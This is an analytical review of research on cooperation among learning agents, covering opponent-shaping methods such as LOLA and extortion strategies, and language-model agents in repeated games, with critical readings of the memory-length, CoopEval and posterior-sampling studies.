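An ordinary learner improves its strategy as if the partner's will stay the same. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the partner's next learning step into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to raise

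V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. The agent differentiates through the step, meaning that it calculates how a small change in its own strategy would change what the partner learns.

Suppose that Column cooperates with probability 1/2 in each round, and that Row cooperates with probability x after Column cooperates and never after Column defects. In the running example, if we ignore the first round, raising Column's probability of cooperating changes Column's payoff per round by 3x − 1 times the increase. Column therefore learns to cooperate more if x is above 1/3, and less if x is below 1/3.

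An ordinary learner in Row's position does not account for this effect. With Column's behaviour fixed, each unit of x lowers Row's payoff by 0.75 points per round, so Row learns to reciprocate less and Column then learns to defect. A LOLA agent also takes into account the benefit of making Column more cooperative. At x = 1/3 this benefit is 10η per unit of x, where η is the size of Column's learning step, so Row learns to reciprocate more if η is above 0.075.

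Two LOLA agents learned tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas independent learners had kept defecting. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers. But LOLA agents need to know or estimate the partner's parameters, and they assume the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) notes that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes it can shape the other without being shaped in return.

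### From extortion to cooperation

A later approach lets an agent learn from experience how its behaviour affects a partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train an agent on a long sequence of matches with an ordinary learner, which updates its strategy between matches. The agent sees the whole sequence, while the ordinary learner sees only the current match. The agent doesn't need access to its partner's parameters or learning rule.

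Most learners update on a batch of matches, which makes an agent's influence on its partner's learning hard to detect. If the partner averages over 100 parallel matches, one action in one match shifts its update by only about a hundredth as much as it would with a single match, but that shift affects all 100 of the next matches. The method of Meulemans and colleagues adds up these small effects. An earlier method, M-FOS, overweights the current match by a factor equal to the batch size. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, agents trained with M-FOS ended up defecting.

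Against ordinary learners, the agents learned extortion, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One such strategy for the running example cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Without discounting, it ensures that the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner earns the most by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73, and an ordinary learner that follows its own interest ends up accepting this split.

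Two extortioners of this kind do badly together because they defect forever after their first mutual defection. But Meulemans and colleagues found that when two learning-aware agents with extortionate strategies trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each learned to cooperate more under pressure from the other. Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents from the start never escaped mutual defection. They had no ordinary learners to observe, so they couldn't discover that their actions influence what a partner learns. Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with ordinary learners reached stable cooperation.

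This also explains when LOLA works. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, its model of its partner stays close to the real partner, which resists extortion. If it looks many steps ahead, the modeled partner gives in to extortion, so both agents learn to extort and earn little. Looking twenty steps ahead produced a strategy that extorted a newly trained ordinary learner.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation with simpler training. Their agents were neural networks that could adapt to a partner within a 100-round match. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against randomly generated strategies that depended only on the previous round, without being told which it faced. The agents learned to work out their partner's strategy and respond to it. Adapting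 made them vulnerable to extortion, just like ordinary learners, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation.

The agents defected against each other when Weis and colleagues either told them whom they were facing or removed the random strategies from training. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on the mix of training partners as well as on the learning method. Developers who train agents separately would each have to provide a suitable mix.

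Most of these experiments involve two players and a simple game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method for larger settings that changes how strongly training reinforces each action. The method favours actions that benefit the other agents when an agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm them when it has done worse. This builds reciprocity into the learning rule. The method can handle more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information.

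## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can play a repeated game without being trained on it. Its training data probably covers tit for tat and the folk theorem in most cases, so the agent doesn't have to discover reciprocity by trial and error as a Q-learner does. But it may still fail to apply this knowledge when told that play will probably continue.

### Longer histories at a continuation probability of 0.99

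Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to maximise their long-run total payoff. Two or three copies of the same model played each of the four games from CoopEval, where grim trigger can support cooperation when δ is at least 0.625. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each choice. Liu and colleagues varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from none to 80, and ran each combination three times.

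In theory, a longer record shouldn't make cooperation harder to sustain. An agent that sees the last 80 rounds can ignore all but the last two, so it can still use any strategy available to an agent that sees only two. The table shows how often the agents cooperated when they saw two rounds and when they saw 80.

| Model (year of release) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
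|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B (2025) | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
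| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of these 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation declines as the visible history grows. The declines range from 3 percentage points (Mistral in the trust game) to more than 80. They call the other ten "immune" because, they say, cooperation stays at 95% or more, although Qwen's rate in the trust game fell to 90% with ten visible rounds. The same model can be immune in one game but not in others. For example, GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see at least one past round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the other three games.

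These are all open models, and the newest came out in August 2025. The study has no results for the much stronger models released since.

### How long the games lasted and what the rates measure

Liu and colleagues describe matches that continued with probability 0.99 after each round, up to a maximum of 500. With random stopping, a match would last 99 rounds on average, and fewer than 1% would reach round 500. But the matches evidently all ran for 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues report 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 500 for each of the 756 matches (seven models × four games × nine history lengths × three runs). They also give 500 rounds in their notes on the runs without memory and the memory-replacement runs.

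As in the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the prompt stated a 99% chance of continuing, but matches did not end at random. This doesn't invalidate the results, because the agents couldn't know that the match would continue regardless. But it changes what the averages mean, because under real random stopping, more than half of all matches would have ended before filling an 80-round history.

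The cooperation rates also count all 500 rounds equally, whereas discounting at δ = 0.99 gives the first 100 rounds 63% of the weight. In the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B agents gained 14% of the extra payoff that permanent cooperation would have earned over permanent defection, counting all rounds equally. With discounting they gained 34%, because cooperation took a while to collapse.

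In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate fell to 8% in this game, but its agents still earned 3.97 points a round, about two thirds of the way from the stage equilibrium of 2 to the optimum of 5. A pair would earn the same by nearly always claiming 4.

The trust game has a different problem, because one reported score is higher than the rules allow. In CoopEval's version, only player 2 can gain by defecting on a cooperator, and the two players cannot average more than 10 points, yet Qwen averaged 10.03 with 80 visible rounds. The published payoffs fit a game in which both players faced player 2's choice, so that defecting on a cooperator earned 20 points and left the cooperator with 2. If so, a pair that took turns defecting would earn 22 points a round, compared with 20 for mutual cooperation, and a cooperation rate near 50% would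 not necessarily mean that half of the possible gain was lost.

Discounted payoffs, with δ = 0.99, give a fairer summary than the cooperation rate. Averaged over all 28 combinations, the agents captured 82% of the gain from mutual cooperation with two visible rounds and 60% with 80 visible rounds. The cooperation rate fell further, from 77% to 50%.

### Why a long record hurts

Liu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which made the agents' choices partly random, so even a mostly cooperative agent would sometimes defect. When only two rounds are visible, such a defection soon disappears from the prompt, which has the same effect as forgiving it. The defection and every retaliation that followed it stay in the prompt much longer when 80 rounds are visible.

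GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in the public goods game shows how a group can fail to resume cooperation. With two visible rounds, its reasoning was that contributing could encourage the others to contribute. With 20, its rule was to contribute only after both of the others had contributed together. If all three agents follow that rule after cooperation breaks down, none of them will contribute again. By round 500 of a match with 80 visible rounds, the model's reasoning consisted only of a copy of the previous round's result.

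Liu and colleagues tested whether prompt length was the cause by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing the older ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in the trust game.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 60 invented, 20 real | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 25% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 18% | 36% | 29% |
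| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 54% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 46% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 30% | 45% | 38% |

Cooperation recovered even though the prompt was as long as before, so length alone can't explain the decline. But the agents also cooperated more than they did with only two real rounds and no invented ones, so the invented history did more than hide old defections. It gave the agents false evidence that their partner was reliable, and a rational agent might respond to that too. The experiment therefore shows that the content of the record affects cooperation, but not that the models misuse the record.

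In another test with the traveler's dilemma, the invented record included defections as well as cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 42% after a purely cooperative record and 3% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also looked for differences in the models' reasoning by comparing how often they used words about the future and mutual benefit, such as "long-term" and "reputation", with how often they used words about risk and past patterns. With 80 visible rounds, the forward-looking share was 50% in the immune combinations and 34% in the cursed ones. This difference could easily be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since the forward-looking list includes phrases like "maintain cooperation", which agents have more reason to use when they are already cooperating.

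To test the direction of the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, selected regardless of the action chosen. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in three games that were not in the training data: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation still collapsed in some runs at other history lengths.

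The transfer makes it unlikely that the model merely memorised an action label. However, 98% of the reasoning that passed the forward-looking filter ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to think ahead. Scores from play against copies of itself would be the same in either case. Testing the model against a partner that always defects would distinguish the two, because an agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with such a partner.

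When agents have different memory lengths, one can exploit the other. In the trust game, when an agent that could see two past rounds played one that could see 80, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated between 10 and 28 percentage points more often in all five models tested. Liu and colleagues call the short-memory agents "forgivers" and treat their forgiveness as useful. It is useful when every agent has a short memory, but an agent that keeps cooperating with a partner that mostly defects is worse off. In the three-player public goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed in 38% of rounds, while its two long-memory partners contributed in 5%. With Llama-4-Scout, by contrast, mixed groups cooperated more in this game than groups in which all agents had the same memory length.

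### Repetition compared with contracts and mediators

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, used a window close to the short ones that worked best for Liu and colleagues. It showed agents the last three rounds and stated a δ of 0.8. The agents ran on newer and mostly stronger models: GPT-4o (2024), Qwen3-30B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (all 2025). Gemini was entered once with reasoning and once without. Models played each other as well as copies of themselves. Each match lasted 15 rounds, with payoffs weighted by δ, which leaves out only 3.5% of the total weight in an infinitely repeated game.

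CoopEval compares repetition with three other ways to make cooperation an equilibrium. Under reputation, partners change every round, but agents see how their current partner has behaved. Under mediation, agents can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule is public, for example "cooperate if both players delegate, and otherwise defect". Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. For example, in the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract could require each player to pay the other 2 points if the other cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

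The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows how much of the gain from mutual defection to full cooperation they achieved.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
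| Reputation, with past partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition helps a great deal on average, but the effect varies between games, and the critical discount factor doesn't predict which games benefit most. The traveler's dilemma has the lowest critical discount factor of the four games, at 0.25, yet agents playing it achieved barely a third of the possible gain. The trust game has the highest critical discount factor and the best result. That result somewhat overstates how well the agents cooperated, because the total payoff depends only on whether player 1 invests. If player 2 then keeps everything, the pair still earns the full 20 points.

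GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In a three-player group, one such agent is enough to make cooperation fail. Contracts avoid this problem by making cooperation the best action even for an agent that expects the others to defect. However, contracts need someone to enforce the payments and mediation needs a trusted third party, while repetition needs neither.

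Reputation did poorly at sustaining cooperation, and more information about past partners made it do worse. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. This is hard to reconcile with any equilibrium for games with changing partners. The gossip experiments were much more successful, but they used written judgements instead of raw action records, a different game, and groups that shared one model, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

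Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six entries and let the shares of the better earners grow over 1,000 steps. Under repetition, the fraction of the possible gain achieved rose from 59% to 99%. It also rose to nearly 100% under mediation and contracts, but without any mechanism it fell from 7% to 2%.

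The rise under repetition is encouraging because the models that did best were ones that could cooperate with each other. But the calculation changed only how common each model was, and no model learned anything. Permanent defection is also stable under repetition, so a population that started with mostly uncooperative models might not reach the same result.

### Do models respond to the discount factor?

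Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma and concluded that it has little effect on behaviour in the repeated game. They note that Pal and colleagues (2026) found the same with five language models. The table shows their results alongside how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for cooperation to become worthwhile, which is (1 − δ)/δ for these payoffs.

| Stated δ | Probability of a grim-trigger partner needed | Gain achieved under repetition | Gain achieved under reputation (partner's record only) |
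|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43% | 86% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 77% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 84% | 32% |

The critical discount factor here is 0.5, and cooperation is risk dominant from 2/3 upwards. All three values are above both thresholds, so the flat result under repetition doesn't contradict the theory. Experienced people would probably cooperate more at 0.9 than at 0.7 because the required probability falls, but agents that already achieve 86% of the gain have little room to improve.

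The reputation result is stranger because the gain from reputation falls as δ rises, although a higher chance of future rounds should make a good record more valuable. Even this isn't a strict contradiction, because the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play, but no incentive in the game explains why the gain falls.

A proper test has to include values of δ below the threshold, as the gossip experiments did. Average cooperation in those experiments rose with the stated δ, although the prompt may have made δ more prominent by explaining how to check for an equilibrium. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, people playing against a grim-trigger program also cooperated much more when δ was high than when it was low.

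Models can therefore respond to δ, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so by default. There is also little evidence about the effect of 0.99 in particular, because Liu and colleagues used only that value and CoopEval stopped at 0.9. If a model treats everything from 0.7 upwards as "the game will probably go on", raising δ to 0.99 would hardly change its behaviour, even though its incentives would change a great deal.

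### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

Tewolde and colleagues cite Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less and tend to free-ride. If this held in general, progress in AI would make cooperation between agents harder.

In CoopEval, nearly all the models defected in single-round games, including Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, and Gemini 3 Flash run without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own points, which in these games means defecting. A model that cooperates anyway has either misunderstood the game or ignored the instruction, so a decline in such cooperation isn't evidence that better reasoning makes agents less cooperative when cooperating would earn them more points.

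Gemini provides the cleanest comparison of play with and without reasoning, because the same model played both ways. The differences were too small to matter. Under repetition, its average payoff was 63% of the possible gain with reasoning and 65% without. Under mediation, it was 87% with reasoning and 85% without.

Liu and colleagues repeated all their games with a prompt that asked only for an action, without reasoning, and argue that explicit reasoning amplifies the memory curse. In their most striking example, which is also the largest drop in the study, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it. Across the 28 combinations with 80 visible rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17, made no difference in seven and raised it in four. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53%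 of the time with it.

Averages over all 28 combinations show a more interesting pattern:

| Visible past rounds | Cooperation with reasoning | Cooperation without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 80 | 50% | 60% |

With no visible history, an agent can't punish a defection, so rational agents would defect, and the agents that reasoned mostly did. Agents that didn't reason still cooperated about half of the time, and almost always in the prisoner's dilemma. Seeing two past rounds lets agents reciprocate, and it raised cooperation by 54 percentage points with reasoning and by 23 without. Reasoning thus made the agents more sensitive to whether cooperation could be enforced. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models and gossip.

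The bottom row supports a weaker form of Liu and colleagues' claim. The drop from two to 80 visible rounds was 27 points with reasoning and 15 without, so a long history hurts in both cases, but more when the model writes about it. An agent that reviews 80 rounds in words will tend to list old defections, which can then serve as a reason to defect again.

Two problems weaken the comparison. The GPT-OSS models are built to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned even when instructed to give only the action. Also, the published no-reasoning results for three visible rounds closely resemble the results with reasoning. For example, in the public goods game without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time with three visible rounds and 0% with any other number. These three-round runs may have used the wrong prompt, so the table omits them.

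### Planning against a guessed strategy

The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares a model that plans one round ahead with one that plans for the rest of the game.

The one-round method, SCoT, comes from Akata and colleagues (2025). The agent predicts its partner's next action and then chooses the best reply to it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either action, so two SCoT agents that reason correctly will defect permanently at any δ, including 0.99. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but SCoT can't reach a cooperative equilibrium that depends on later punishment, because it considers only the next round.

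Kang's alternative is posterior-sampling best response. The agent starts with a list of strategies its partner might be using, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it over the rest of the game. If it draws grim trigger at δ = 0.99, the best response is to cooperate. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation, since their output is random and seems to follow one hypothesis at a time.

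Drawing one strategy loses something compared with weighing them all. If the payoffs in each round are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the normalised loss is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the listed strategies. This is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two strategies at 50% each the bound is 0.5, at 90% and 10% it is 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.02. As the agent becomes sure of its partner's strategy, the loss disappears.

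Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, with probability 1 and without special training. The result holds for any discount factors below 1, and agents need not share the same one. It rests on three assumptions:

- The stage game is not one of a class in which every player does worse by committing to any single action than by being held to their minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, since committing to defection secures the minmax payoff of 1. Farrell and Maskin's version of rock, paper, scissors does not.
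- No agent's initial beliefs rule out anything that can actually happen.
- The agent's list is finite and includes the partner's true strategy, and play eventually reveals it. The agent need not distinguish between strategies that would give it the same future payoffs whatever it did.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy when both agents are learning. If the partner is also sampling and updating, its true strategy is its whole learning procedure rather than a fixed strategy such as grim trigger or tit for tat. A short list of familiar strategies would not normally include such a procedure.

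Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only some equilibrium, and permanent defection is one. Suppose an agent in the running example thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. An agent that maximised its expected payoff would cooperate, because at δ = 0.99 a 1 in 197 chance of grim trigger is enough to justify it. A sampling agent draws "always defect" half of the time and then defects, which ends cooperation after one round if the partner is playing grim trigger.

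The theorem also applies only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how many rounds that takes. Its measure of closeness gives each future round half the weight of the one before, so being within 0.1% of an equilibrium barely restricts play more than ten rounds ahead. At δ = 0.99, those later rounds account for 90% of the remaining payoff. A smaller tolerance would cover more of them, but agents would presumably take longer to reach it.

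Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B (2026), a small open reasoning model, in five repeated games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to competing marketing promotions. Copies of the model played each other with an ordinary prompt, with SCoT or with posterior sampling. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the predictions. SCoT could reach an equilibrium of the stage game, but sustaining a specified cooperative path required planning over the rest of the game.

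In the planning agent, the model chose a label for its partner's strategy from a fixed menu, and the procedure then simulated several candidate replies and selected the one with the highest total payoff. Kang designed the menus so that observed play could rule out the wrong strategies. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can guess its partner's strategy in such a system, but weaker evidence that the same model would plan this way when simply asked to play.

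### How much depends on the prompt

All three studies use prompts that make cooperation easier to find than it might be in practice. Liu and colleagues told agents in every round that the other player would see their action, which might influence that player's later decisions. CoopEval's prompt for repeated play contains a similar sentence. Someone who deploys an agent to buy or sell goods may not tell it that the other side will remember its actions.

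Kang reviews earlier experiments in which cooperation between language models changed with seemingly minor differences in wording or procedure. Leaving the coaching out of the prompt or stating the number of rounds also had large effects in the bidding experiments by Yao and colleagues and in the gossip experiments.

Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and called the actions A0 and A1 so that models would be less likely to repeat a memorised answer. The prisoner's dilemma is still easy to recognise from its payoffs, and the researchers suspect that its frequent appearance in training data may help explain why models handle it well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, five of the seven models also cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but only Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came close to that in the public goods game,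 even though grim trigger has the same critical discount factor of 0.5 in both games.
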